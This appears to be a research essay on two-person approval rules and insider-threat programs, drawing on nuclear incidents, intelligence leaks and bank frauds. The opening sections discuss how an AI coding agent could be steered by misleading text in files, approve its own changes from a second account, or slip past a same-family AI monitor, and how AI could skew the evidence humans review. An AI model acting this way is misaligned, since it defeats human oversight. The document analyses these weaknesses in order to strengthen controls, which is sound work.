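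Claude now writes a "large majority" of the code that enters Anthropic's production codebases, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), which cites the company's August risk report. Two-person review works best when the author understands the change. If an engineer asks Claude for code, glances at it and submits it, the engineer and the reviewer count as the two trusted people, but the reviewer may be the only one who has read it properly. Review by two trusted people besides the engineer would restore the second reading.

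SLSA also lets an organization exempt a "trusted robot" from two-party review, provided that no single person acting alone can influence the robot's identity or code. The exemption suits simple programs, such as one that updates outside software components. An AI agent could formally meet this condition and still be easy to manipulate, because a misleading sentence in a file it reads may change what it does even if nobody changes its code.

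An agent that controlled two accounts could also propose a change from one and approve it from the other. Requiring the approver to be human prevents this only if the system can tell whether a human is using the account.

In February 2026, Anthropic's policy was to have humans review code before it entered shared codebases. A Claude model also checked proposed changes for common errors, security holes, and mismatches between a change's stated purpose and its actual effects. The check for mismatches is valuable because a human reviewer who has heard a convincing explanation may read the code less critically. Where appropriate, the company also ran automatic tests of fixed security rules, for instance to confirm that two machines could not communicate if they weren't supposed to.

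Human approval was weaker at the earlier stage, when engineers worked with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Most users let the agent change code and run simple commands without asking, and it usually asked before running a command outside the user's approved list. Anthropic judged that even simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant could get past users, because they so rarely saw a malicious one.

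Anthropic therefore had another Claude model, Opus 4.5, supervise the agent's work. For more than 90% of employees, it checked at least a tenth of the agent's code edits and commands. It raised about 10,000 flags a week. A different Claude model filtered out common false alarms and summarized the rest, and a human researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. In tests with staged attacks, the supervisor caught 91% of 187 subtle cases and nearly all of 83 others from outside researchers. Anthropic had not tested the filter in the same way, so the filter could have discarded a flag on a real attack.

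These are good detection rates, but the supervisor belonged to the same family of models as the agents it watched. If similar training had led both to treat an unsafe shortcut as normal, the agent would take the shortcut and the supervisor would not flag it. Staged attacks reveal little about how often this happens. The supervisor also checked work mostly after it was done and, unlike an approver, could not withhold consent.

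Human judgment can also be the weaker check, as Anthropic found with its training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practice. By spring 2026, automated reviews were flagging flawed environments faster than staff could deal with them. In April the company froze changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using. Human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissals. But if one person can dismiss an AI reviewer's warning, that person still has the final say. Requiring a second person to agree to each dismissal would be slower but seems worthwhile for serious warnings.

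By January 2027, Anthropic aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and have AI search them for concerning behavior by both human and AI insiders. This could expose patterns that someone reviewing a single change would miss, but the people who act on the results will depend on AI to choose what they see. Risk reports could have a similar problem. Under Anthropic's scaling policy, once AI does much of the research behind these reports, developers should consider whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence. If they have, the chief executive, the safety official and the board could all approve the same mistake.

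## What do insider-threat programs add to a second signature?

An approver judges one request at a time, mostly from what the requester supplies. An insider-threat program is an organization's ongoing effort to notice when someone with legitimate access has become a danger. Its staff screen people before giving them access, watch for changes in behavior, log activity on computer systems, and take reports from colleagues.

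When an outsider has persuaded the treasurer to move the company's reserves, the approver sees a payment request with its paperwork in order. But a colleague may have noticed that the treasurer now quotes the same new adviser in every meeting, and logs may show that the treasurer copied account records at midnight. This evidence is useful because it does not come from the treasurer. An insider-threat program also covers approvers, which makes it less likely that the second signer is already working for the attacker.

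### Vetting people who handle nuclear weapons

The US armed forces vet people with nuclear duties through the Personnel Reliability Program. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024) requires certification for every designated nuclear post, and certification is never permanent. A certifying official must frequently observe each member's behavior and performance. Members agree to let this official and medical staff review information about their lives on and off duty, including medical, police and credit records. Uniformed members take a drug test every calendar year. If a doctor prescribes a sedating drug that could impair critical decisions, the certifying official must be told immediately. Reservists who go more than 75 days without nuclear duty or training come off the active list until the official has reviewed their records and interviewed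 them.

Members must also report anything that might affect their own reliability or a colleague's. Failing to do so can itself cast doubt on them.

The certifying official can suspend a member immediately and without anyone else's approval. Decertification, which lasts longer, also needs the approval of a second, reviewing official. ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025) lists the grounds that make removal mandatory. Some are specific, such as drug dealing, a severe substance use disorder, or ever having used a drug that could cause flashbacks. Another is that the certifying official has lost confidence in the person.

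That last ground lets an official act on a vague worry before anything has gone wrong. An officer like Harold Hering could also lose his post under it for asking an awkward question. The Air Force manual offers some protection by forbidding officials to decertify people solely to avoid risk. It also states that removal is not a punishment, which should make members somewhat more willing to report their own problems.

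### Federal agencies, and the NSA after Snowden

In October 2011 President Obama extended the idea to every agency that uses classified computer networks. The White House's *Executive Order 13587* required each one to set up an insider-threat program, put a senior official in charge of protecting and sharing classified information, and assess its own compliance. A task force under the attorney general and the director of national intelligence had a year to write binding minimum standards. The president sent these standards to agencies in November 2012 with a memorandum, the White House's *National Insider Threat Policy and Minimum Standards* (2012).

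The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) covers the main elements of a program: a senior official, program staff, employee training, access to information, monitoring of network activity, and a process for combining the findings and acting on them. Combining them matters because a personnel office may know that an employee has had a bitter dispute with a manager, while the computer department knows that the same person has started downloading unusual files. The executive order also bars agencies from using these programs to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower laws protect.

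These rules were new when Edward Snowden, a system administrator working for a contractor, copied about 1.5 million documents from the National Security Agency (NSA) between August 2012 and May 2013. Rappler reported that Keith Alexander, the agency's director, said no red flags had gone up. In July 2013 Alexander announced that an administrator could access or move key information only with another administrator present. The agency also locked its server rooms so that only a two-person team could enter. According to CBS News' *Officials say new anti-leak measures set at NSA*, the agency had some 15,000 sites to fix, and some small ones had only one administrator. Schneier (2013), in *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*, suggested that the change had come too late.

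Three years later, the Department of Defense Inspector General checked seven of the NSA's 40 new security measures, chosen because they concerned the highest risks. The agency had fully carried out two and partly carried out two more, including two-person access to data centers and machine rooms. The auditors found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited. Unlocked racks weaken two-person control at the door, because one of the pair can open a rack while the other looks away.

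The remaining three measures had failed. The NSA had not reduced the number of people with privileged access or the number allowed to move data on removable media, and it had not fully installed the technology to monitor privileged users. The year before, it had told Congress that 34 of the 40 measures were complete. The public learned of the audit only when officials released a redacted version in June 2017, as Government Executive (2017) reported.

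*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) had already warned managers not to assume that staff follow security rules. This is one of ten lessons Bunn and Sagan draw from failures at nuclear sites, intelligence agencies, banks and elsewhere. Most of the ten concern misplaced confidence, such as managers' belief that disloyal people work for other organizations, that background checks have dealt with the problem, that insiders will not conspire, or that one good device will catch a thief. Bunn and Sagan cite a study in which researchers defeated all 120 types of tamper-evident seal they tested, typically in about five minutes and without the usual inspections revealing it.

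Insiders also learn where an organization's defenses are weak. Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Russia, searched the bureau's database for his name to see whether anyone was investigating him. Bunn and Sagan therefore recommend especially close monitoring of the people who know most about an organization's defenses.

### Most alarms are false

Suppose 5 of an organization's 10,000 staff are compromised, and a screening test catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others. These would be very good results for a test of human intentions.

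The test flags 4 of the 5 compromised people and 1% of the 9,995 honest ones, or about 100. Only about 1 in 26 of the people flagged is compromised. If the organization repeats the test every month and the errors fall on people at random, there will be about 1,200 false alarms a year.

Before the test, any given employee had a 1 in 2,000 chance of being compromised. A flag makes that chance about 77 times higher, which justifies a discreet look at the person's recent activity but not dismissal.

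Like a second approver, a second test can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first test's. A test of the same accuracy, given only to the 104 people the first test flagged, would flag about 3 of the 4 compromised people and 1 of the 100 honest ones. But if the first test flagged people because they were in debt, and the second also looks at debt, it will mostly flag the same honest people again.

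False alarms also wear down the people who have to check them. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at Y-12, a site in Tennessee that stores enough highly enriched uranium for thousands of nuclear weapons. They set off several alarms, but nobody checked until they had been hammering on the wall of the storage building for some time. A new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, the cameras for checking them had been broken for months, and the guards had apparently tired of going to look. At a Russian institute that Bunn visited, staff switched off the more sensitive of two radiation monitors every Thursday because work next door caused false alarms that day, so everyone who worked there knew when a theft was less likely to be detected.

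### Would the warning signs fit a persuaded person?

The best-known warning signs come from fraud. For *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) asked investigators about 2,402 cases, about half of which involved more than one perpetrator. In 84% of cases, the perpetrator had shown at least one of 20 behavioral red flags. The most common were living beyond one's means (39%), financial difficulties (29%), and an unusually close relationship with a supplier or customer (17%). Background checks would have found little, because 88% of perpetrators had never been charged with or convicted of a fraud-related offense.

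The 84% figure shows how often fraudsters have red flags, but not how often honest people do, because the survey had no comparison group. The red flags include divorce, irritability and complaints about pay. If only a fifth of honest employees showed one of these signs, an organization of 10,000 would have about 2,000 honest people with a red flag and perhaps 4 compromised ones. The investigators also knew who was guilty when they answered, which may have made ordinary behavior look suspicious.

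A more basic problem is that ACFE's definition of occupational fraud excludes some manipulated insiders. It covers deliberate misuse of an employer's resources for personal enrichment, which includes employees who take bribes but not anyone who acts on a false story or a sincere belief. The persuaded treasurer has no unexplained income and may have no debts. They may also feel no guilt, so they have little reason to become secretive or irritable, and could truthfully tell an interviewer that they have the company's interests at heart.

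Official definitions have sometimes had the same flaw. Bunn and Sagan criticize the International Atomic Energy Agency's guidelines for defining an insider as an "adversary", which implies malice. Their main counterexample is Bruce Ivins, a US Army scientist who, on the best available evidence, mailed the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He seems to have acted mainly to renew interest in the anthrax threat, although he also stood to gain professionally. He had no sympathy with terrorists, so checks for it would have missed him.

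Activity logs are more promising than personality traits because they record what people do, whatever their reasons. An insider who copies a million files out of sincere conviction leaves the same trail as a thief. But logs may miss a persuaded approver, whose only unusual act may be approving the request.

### What colleagues notice

Colleagues may be the best answer to this problem. They know how a person used to think, and can notice when someone cautious becomes certain, starts relying on one new source for everything, or asks others to skip a check. Converts also tend to talk, because they believe they are right and want others to agree. Even in fraud, where perpetrators have reason to keep quiet, tips uncovered 43% of the cases in ACFE's survey, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips.

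But people who notice warning signs do not always act on them. In November 2009 Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas. Over several years he had defended suicide bombers and Osama bin Laden in front of colleagues and supervisors. According to Bunn and Sagan, nobody acted because removing an officer took a lot of work, the Army was short of psychiatrists, and some officers feared that disciplining a Muslim for his political statements would look like discrimination. Hasan was also about to transfer, so his superiors could leave the problem to the next base. His written evaluations were all positive. Two offices of an FBI-led task force knew that he was emailing a suspected terrorist, but each thought the other was monitoring the messages.

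Sharif Mobley, whom Yemen later arrested over alleged links to al-Qaeda, worked at five US nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008. He called non-Muslim coworkers "infidels" and warned fellow union members to look out if a holy war came. The rules required workers to report suspicious behavior, but apparently none of the union members did. In a study of computer sabotage that Bunn and Sagan cite, 97% of the insiders had behaved in ways that worried a supervisor or coworker beforehand, but their organizations had ignored the signs.

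A duty to report therefore has to come with an easy way to report and an obligation on the recipient to look into each report. It also helps to ask for reports of conduct instead of opinions, because many honest people hold unusual views but very few ask a colleague to bypass a control. Employees can also report an attempt to influence them without accusing a coworker. If an outsider presses one approver to support a transfer and the approver reports it, the security team can warn the others before the outsider reaches them. A quorum rule gives an attacker several approvers to try, and such warnings remove much of that advantage.

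Colleague reporting fails if the colleagues have been persuaded too. People who read the same material and trust the same adviser may see nothing odd in a teammate who agrees with them, so the most valuable reports come from outside the requester's circle.

### Personnel security for AI systems

Some researchers now want to apply these methods to AI systems with access to sensitive data. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, call for a "machine equivalent of personnel security". They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and argue that the definition works equally well with "entity" in place of "person". Outsiders could subvert an AI insider with hidden instructions or corrupted training data. Martin and Mercer concede that the evidence for many personnel security practices is limited even for humans.

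AI models already operate on classified networks, but most insider-threat rules refer to a "person" or "personnel" and may not cover them. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a 2026 memo from Apollo Research, recommends that the US government adopt adversarial testing in the setting where a model will work, continuous monitoring that can block harmful actions, and defined grounds for withdrawing access. These measures closely resemble the certification, observation and decertification of nuclear staff.

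The memo calls the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people, which seems too strong. An agency can test a model thousands of times and record everything it does, which would be impossible with a missile officer. But removing one unreliable officer leaves the rest of the crew in place, while a trick that works on one copy of a model will probably work on every other copy, including any the agency uses as an approver.

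## Has a required second person ever averted nuclear use?

Defenders of two-person rules for nuclear weapons often cite Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer who supposedly refused to let his submarine fire a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. If the story is right, the rule requiring his consent may have prevented a nuclear war.

A required second person has averted nuclear use only if the rules demanded that person's consent, the person refused, and somebody would otherwise have used the weapon. The last condition is the hardest to establish, because an officer who orders a weapon made ready may still change his mind, or his subordinates may not carry out the order.

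### Submarine B-59

Four Soviet diesel submarines sailed for Cuba on October 1, 1962, each carrying one nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) reports that the US Navy closely tracked three of them without knowing about the nuclear torpedoes. On October 27, American destroyers surrounded one of the three, B-59, and dropped practice depth charges the size of hand grenades as a signal to surface. Washington had explained the signal to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, but the submarine commanders told the National Security Archive (2012), a research group that publishes declassified documents, that the message never reached them.

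In the popular version, three officers on B-59 then voted on whether to fire. *Vasili Alexandrovich Arkipov* (2010), a post on Arms Control Wonk by the analyst Michael Krepon, describes a "private compact" between them. If they could not reach Moscow, they would fire only if all three agreed. Two voted to fire and Arkhipov voted against. Krepon added that oral histories are only as reliable as the storytellers' memories.

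Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team aboard B-59, gives a less orderly account in *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*. The submarine was still underwater, its batteries were almost dead, the temperature was above 45°C, and men were fainting in the bad air. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, had been unable to contact Moscow. After an especially strong explosion, he summoned the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo and told him to get it ready. "We will die, but we will sink them all," he shouted. Savitsky then controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface. Orlov does not mention a vote or a refusal.

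The National Security Archive (2022) places the most dangerous moment later that night, after B-59 had surfaced to charge its batteries. Savitsky and Arkhipov had climbed the conning tower when American aircraft flew low overhead, shone searchlights at them and fired past the submarine. Savitsky thought war had begun and ordered an urgent dive and the preparation of the nuclear torpedo, but a signaling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signaling and not attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

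This is the most careful reconstruction available, but the part about the stairway and Arkhipov comes from Ryurik Ketov, who commanded a different submarine and described the incident to an Archive researcher in 2012. Two officers from B-59, Anatoly Leonenko and Viktor Mikhailov, confirm that Savitsky ordered the dive and called for the torpedo. Neither they nor Orlov witnessed the exchange on the tower.

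Arkhipov witnessed the incident but said very little about it. In his only public account, a 1997 conference talk published as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he said the searchlights had blinded the captain, Savitsky, who "physically could not give any orders". When Savitsky could see again, it was clear that the plane was firing past them. This is hard to reconcile with Ketov's version, in which Savitsky ordered a dive. Arkhipov did not mention his own part or any order to prepare a nuclear weapon. He had a motive to leave things out, because he was angry that a newspaper had revealed the incident in 1995 and called the article part of a plan to destroy the Soviet armed forces.

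Arkhipov said that a captain under fire could have dived by instinct, and that once the submarine was underwater, nobody would have asked whether the plane had been shooting at it or only near it.

Gary Slaughter, an American who handled communications with B-59 from the destroyer USS Cony, supports part of the story. In Task & Purpose's *A Soviet Nuclear Torpedo, An American Destroyer, And The Cuban Missile Crisis*, he recalls that a Navy plane dropped blinding flares to take photographs, and that B-59 turned to point its forward torpedo tubes at the Cony. On his captain's orders, Slaughter signaled an apology by flashing light, and the submarine acknowledged it and turned away. Slaughter saw the submarine's movements but had no view of what was ordered aboard, and he learned about the nuclear torpedo only decades later.

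An article in Peace News, which draws on the historian Serhii Plokhy's book *Nuclear Folly*, gives another version. In it, Savitsky had already reached the control room and ordered the torpedo prepared for firing at the Cony. The signals officer got stuck while following him down, which left Arkhipov on the bridge long enough to see the apology and shout to Savitsky to stop. Peace News suggests these accounts may not contradict Orlov's, because Savitsky may have called for the torpedo twice, once underwater and once on the surface.

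In 2002, according to Burr and Blanton, the other submarine commanders did not believe that Savitsky would have given such an order. But by 2012 one of them, Ketov, was describing the order himself. The evidence that Savitsky called for the torpedo has therefore become stronger, though the details remain uncertain. Arkhipov probably also helped to calm him.

### Did the rules require Arkhipov's consent?

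The evidence for a formal three-person rule is weak. In Krepon's version, the requirement rests on a private promise between the officers. The National Interest's *Did You Know?* (2020) describes something closer to a standing rule, under which the captain and the political officer could normally have launched the torpedo together, and Arkhipov's consent mattered only because he was aboard as chief of staff of the submarine brigade. The two accounts differ on where the requirement came from, and neither Orlov nor Arkhipov mentions one.

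The written instruction Arkhipov quoted covered conventional weapons, which a captain could use on an order from the head of the navy or if someone attacked the submarine. The National Security Archive reports that captains had oral instructions to use the nuclear torpedoes if the Americans attacked and breached the hull. On that evidence, a captain with a breached hull could have decided alone to use them.

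An incident on B-130, another of the four submarines, suggests a different requirement. Burr and Blanton recount that Captain Nikolai Shumkov, also under practice depth charges, ordered his crew to prepare the torpedoes, including the nuclear one. The officer responsible for the weapon's security warned him that nobody could arm it without permission from headquarters.

B-130 is therefore a better example of required consent than B-59, although the consent had to come from headquarters, not from colleagues aboard. But it fails the third test. Shumkov was trying to impress the political officer, and then told his subordinates he had no intention of using the torpedo "because we would go up with it if we did".

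Headquarters' permission may have been the rule for all four submarines, with the oral instructions as an exception for emergencies. Russian documents about the operation that might settle this remain secret.

B-59 does no better on the second test. Arkhipov told Savitsky what he could see, and Savitsky listened. No first-hand account describes a veto, in which Savitsky would have insisted on firing and Arkhipov would have withheld a necessary consent.

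It is also unclear whether Savitsky would otherwise have fired. In Orlov's version, Savitsky gave up the idea after an outburst, and Orlov thought an accident was a greater danger than a deliberate launch. In Ketov's version, the torpedo officer still had to receive and obey the order, and Savitsky would have had time to reconsider. But Savitsky believed he was under attack, and diving would have cut him off from the evidence that he was not.

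The Archive's director, Thomas Blanton, said in 2002 that Arkhipov "saved the world". Twenty years later the Archive wrote more cautiously that he had helped Savitsky avoid a potentially catastrophic decision. The later wording fits the evidence better, but it still gives Arkhipov a great deal of credit. Even if there was only a one in ten chance that Savitsky would have fired without him, removing that risk would be among the most useful things any officer has done.

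### The Okinawa launch order

John Bordne, an Air Force missile mechanic in 1962, has said that a crew commander refused a launch order. Tovish (2015) recounts his story in *The Okinawa Missiles of October*. Early on October 28, the missile operations center on Okinawa, a Japanese island under US control, broadcast its usual time check and weather report to eight launch crews, which together controlled 32 nuclear cruise missiles. The broadcast ended with a coded order to launch, and all three parts of the code matched those the crews held.

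Captain William Bassett, the senior launch officer on the shift, doubted the launch order. US forces had not gone to DEFCON 1, the highest alert level, and crews expected a launch order only at that level. Three of his four missiles had targets outside the Soviet Union, which made no sense to the crew, and no Soviet weapon had hit Okinawa. Bassett pretended that the broadcast had been unclear and asked the center to repeat it, and the center repeated the same order.

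At another launch center, a lieutenant whose targets were all in the Soviet Union told his crew to go ahead. Bassett ordered two armed airmen to shoot the lieutenant if he tried to launch without confirmation. Bordne then remarked that the major who read the order had sounded bored. Bassett telephoned the major and demanded that he either raise the alert level or cancel the launch, and the major canceled it.

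The incident probably did not happen as Bordne describes, but three days after Tovish's article appeared, the story was circulating under The Intercept's headline *How One Air Force Captain Saved the World From Accidental Nuclear War* (2015).

Six other airmen who served at the Okinawa missile sites during the crisis told the military newspaper Stars and Stripes that they did not believe the account. One of them, Gene Stirewalt, helped review the launch crews' work and said his team would have been "neck-deep" in any investigation. Air Force historians found no record of the incident, according to the newspaper's article *Cold War missileers refute Okinawa near launch*.

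The supporting testimony also proved unreliable. *U.S. Veterans Reveal 1962 Nuclear Close Call Dodged in Okinawa* (Ota, 2015), the article in which the Japanese news agency Kyodo first published the story, reported that a second veteran had confirmed it anonymously. Stars and Stripes found this man, who had served on Bordne's crew. He said he had been in the power room and had never heard of a launch order until Bordne told him about it more than fifty years later.

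Technical details also count against the story. George Mindling, who maintained the same type of missile in Germany, had heard Bordne's account years earlier but left it out of a history he co-wrote because he could not verify it. In *Near Nuclear Launch*, Mindling (2025) found no evidence that forces in the Pacific had gone to DEFCON 2, as Bordne says they did. A launch officer who served on Okinawa in 1965 and 1966 told Mindling that crews received no codes mid-shift and did not know their missiles' targets.

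Bordne's story also seems to have changed. Mitchell interviewed him and two other veterans about the same nights for *Seconds Away From Midnight* (2012), which reported that the telephone that would have brought a launch order "stayed silent". Bordne asked Mitchell to write that the crews were not told where the missiles were going, but three years later he said that his crew had read the targets aloud. Secrecy may explain some of this, since Bordne says the Air Force only recently gave him permission to tell the story.

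There are still reasons not to dismiss the story completely. Scott Sagan, who has studied nuclear accidents, told Stars and Stripes that its absence from the squadron's records would not disprove it, because organizations sometimes cover up embarrassing events. Bruce Blair, the former missile officer, found the account plausible because he knew of other launch orders that had been sent by mistake. In 1967 the crew of a nuclear-armed aircraft on a carrier received a real attack order instead of an exercise order. In the early 1970s Strategic Air Command retransmitted an exercise launch order as a real one. Both times, the codes or the message format revealed the error.

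Those two mistakes are better evidence for formal checks than Bordne's story is, but the check was on the message and did not depend on a second person refusing. Bordne says the codes on Okinawa were correct, so the same check would not have helped there.

Even if Bordne is right about everything, Okinawa fails the first test. Bassett received the order himself and questioned it; he was not a second person whose consent someone else needed. Guns held back the lieutenant, not the lack of someone's consent. It is also unclear whether launching required two people. In Perkins and Tritten (2015), a published email exchange with a Stars and Stripes reporter, the veterans' leader Joe Perkins recalls that his own missile crews needed two keys, one held by the launch officer and one by the crew chief. But Perkins worked on a different launch system, and Mindling's source said that the Okinawa missiles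 had no launch keys.

### Checks that no rule required

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at an early-warning center near Moscow on September 26, 1983, when satellites reported a missile launch from the United States and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. A real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, the satellite system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

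Petrov's job was to pass on warnings. A launch did not require his consent, and he had no launch order to refuse. Other people would have decided how to respond to his report, and they might well have waited for radar to confirm the attack. But a confident report from him would have given Soviet leaders a false picture with only minutes to question it. Petrov later said that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that his colleagues might have reported an attack because soldiers learn to follow procedure.

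Schlesinger and Milley were worried about the president, not a machine. The account of Schlesinger's 1974 instruction to commanders comes from his own recollection years later. Nixon gave no nuclear order, so nobody knows whether the commanders would have checked with Schlesinger first.

Milley acted on January 8, 2021, two days after a crowd attacked the US Capitol. The journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa reported that he called together senior officers from the Pentagon's command center, reviewed the nuclear launch procedure, and had each of them confirm that Milley would be part of it. The president did not order a launch in this case either.

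Neither man had a lawful veto, but Schlesinger's instruction is harder to defend because it gave a role to the secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, who had no place in the military chain of command. Milley was the president's main military adviser as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and he told Congress that he was only making sure the usual consultation took place. Joining that consultation was within his role, but if the officers understood that they should not act without him, he had given himself a veto.

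An unofficial check has no rules about when it applies or who may use it. An official who could delay an unstable president's order could also delay a sound order if somebody convinced him that the president was unstable. That official is another target for a manipulator, and because the check is secret, nobody can review how he uses it.

### Why the record favors a calm colleague over a veto

None of these cases passes all three tests. That is not strong evidence against two-person rules, because their main purpose is to prevent anyone from acting alone. An officer who considers firing a missile but gives up because he would need a partner leaves no record, so the rule may have worked this way many times or never.

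The surviving stories are a poor sample. The B-59 incident became public after 33 years and Bordne's account after more than 50, when key participants had died. People also remember a near-disaster more readily if it has a hero. If two officers had agreed to act on a false alarm and a broken switch had stopped them, neither would have had much reason to talk about it. So these cases can't show how often a second person stops a mistake rather than going along with it.

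B-59 is the best documented case in which someone may have been close to using a nuclear weapon. Arkhipov seems to have helped by staying calm and seeing something that the captain, Savitsky, could not. His position in the brigade probably made Savitsky more willing to listen to him. A formal veto might have helped if Savitsky had refused to listen, but the evidence does not show that Arkhipov had one or needed it.

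Arkhipov's location also mattered because he could see the American signals himself from the tower. If he had been in the control room with a formal vote, and heard only gunfire and Savitsky's report of an attack, he might have voted to fire.

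## How do insiders get around the rule together?

Near misses with nuclear weapons are rare and hard to reconstruct, but fraud examiners investigate thousands of cases in which insiders got past their employer's controls. In the 2026 survey by ACFE, the examiners' association, 49% of cases had two or more perpetrators. The median loss was $55,000 with one perpetrator, $125,000 with two, and $324,000 with three or more.

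When ACFE asked who else had taken part, other employees made up 48% of the answers, vendors 29% and customers 11%. A supplier who pays a purchasing manager a kickback, for example, counts as a second perpetrator without touching the approval system. So perhaps only a quarter of all the cases involved a second employee, and some of those employees will not have been approvers. The larger losses in cases with accomplices don't prove that accomplices make a theft bigger, since a big theft may need more people.

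ACFE also asked which weakness in the organization's controls had contributed most to the fraud. A lack of controls came first (33%), followed by override of existing controls (19%) and a lack of management review (18%). Override was the main weakness in about a fifth of cases, whether the fraudster was a junior employee, a manager or an executive. Junior employees may override controls without pulling rank, by using exceptions they know nobody questions.

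These figures probably overstate the share of frauds with several perpetrators, because ACFE asked each examiner to describe only the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. Of 10,276 survey responses, 2,402 were usable. The figures also leave out frauds that nobody discovered.

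The survey also can't show how often controls work. Suppose 1,000 employees consider stealing, a rule requiring a second signature deters 950, and the other 50 find a partner. Examiners would see only the 50. They would also see 50 if only 100 employees had considered stealing and the rule had deterred half. Individual cases don't reveal the success rate either, but they do show how the rule fails.

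### One person holds both roles: Barings

In 1992, Nick Leeson became general manager and head trader of Barings Futures Singapore, part of a British merchant bank. His authorized job was to make low-risk trades that profited from small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges. Instead, he bet heavily on the direction of Japanese share and bond prices.

Normally a trader makes deals and a separate "back office" confirms and records them. Leeson ran both, so he could hide his losses in secret accounts and send false reports to London. Kenneth Clarke, the British finance minister, gave Parliament the official inquiry's findings in July 1995. According to the parliamentary record (Hansard, 1995), the losses passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994, and reached £827 million after the bank collapsed in February 1995.

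Leeson needed no accomplice in Singapore, but he needed London to send money, and that step should have worked as a second approval. Managers in London believed they were lending to clients, yet they didn't ask why the loans exceeded £300 million when the clients had put up only about £31 million in collateral. Nobody independently checked Leeson's requests or compared them with known trades.

Barings' internal auditors recommended in 1994 that Leeson give up the back office, but the bank did not make the change, perhaps partly because he appeared so successful. Their report, quoted in The Independent, warned that losing him to a competitor would speed the "erosion of Barings Futures Singapore's profitability". The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) reports that Barings' draft accounts for 1994 showed a profit of £102 million, after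 setting aside the same amount for bonuses. The accounts left out £185 million of losses from that year. Many of the people best placed to question Leeson's profits therefore stood to gain from them.

Separating the two jobs even at the end of 1994 might have saved the bank, which then had about £350 million in capital. The inquiry could not establish whether Leeson had acted alone, but because he controlled both offices, he did not need to persuade or bribe anyone there.

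### Requester and approver collude: Punjab National Bank

Indian importers can often borrow more cheaply from a bank abroad if their own bank promises to repay the loan should they default. The promise is called a letter of undertaking. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *GOI v. Nirav Modi* (2022), an extradition ruling, describes how Punjab National Bank, a large state-controlled lender, was supposed to issue one:

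1. The importer submits invoices and shipping papers.
2. The branch head approves the letter if the importer has enough credit with the bank or deposits 110% of the amount in cash.
3. Staff send the promise to the foreign bank over SWIFT, the network banks use to exchange payment messages.
4. Staff also enter it in the bank's accounting system, so the bank knows what it may have to pay.

Sending the message itself takes two people. As Business Standard explains, one employee fills it in and a supervisor endorses it.

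Prosecutors allege that Gokulnath Shetty, a deputy manager at a Mumbai branch, and Manoj Kharat, a junior employee, sent such letters for companies belonging to the diamond dealer Nirav Modi without approval, cash deposits or accounting entries. *Order Below Exhibit No. 517* (2025), from the Special CBI Court in Mumbai, gives the prosecution's count as 1,214 letters between 2011 and 2017, worth about $3.73 billion. New loans repaid old ones, so the unpaid amount was smaller, about £729 million. There was little paperwork to find, as an employee of Modi's group told investigators that he delivered each set of documents to Shetty and collected the bank's originals a few days later.

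The scheme came to light in January 2018, months after Shetty retired. When Modi's companies asked for new letters, Shetty's successors wanted cash deposits and found no record of the old ones. An enforced two-week absence might have exposed the scheme years earlier. According to NDTV's *PNB Internal Report Reveals Lapses That Led To $2 Billion Fraud*, bank policy limited staff to three years in one office, but Shetty stayed for seven despite three transfer orders.

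It is less clear that two insiders simply colluded here. Astro Awani's *Eyes wide shut* recounts that Kharat's uncle told a reporter his nephew was "just following orders of superiors" and did not know what he was doing. The Oman Observer's *Officials illegally accessed Level-5 SWIFT password, shared with firm* (2018) reports that Shetty told investigators he had improperly obtained a high-level password and shared it with others, including directors of Modi's company. If so, the system may have recorded two approvals when only one person had made a decision. Requiring more approvals would not have helped much, because someone with enough passwords can supply them all.

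Modi's lawyers say instead that the bank knowingly gave his companies a largely unsecured line of credit. The English judge found this implausible given the amount of unsecured debt, and said the letters' absence from the accounts did not fit with an open arrangement. But the judge had to decide only whether there was enough evidence for a trial, not whether Modi was guilty. In March 2026 a London court refused to reopen his appeal against extradition, according to 3 Raymond Buildings' *Nirav Modi application to reopen extradition appeal refused* (2026). The ICC, an international business organization, reports that Shetty admits issuing letters but denies profiting from them.

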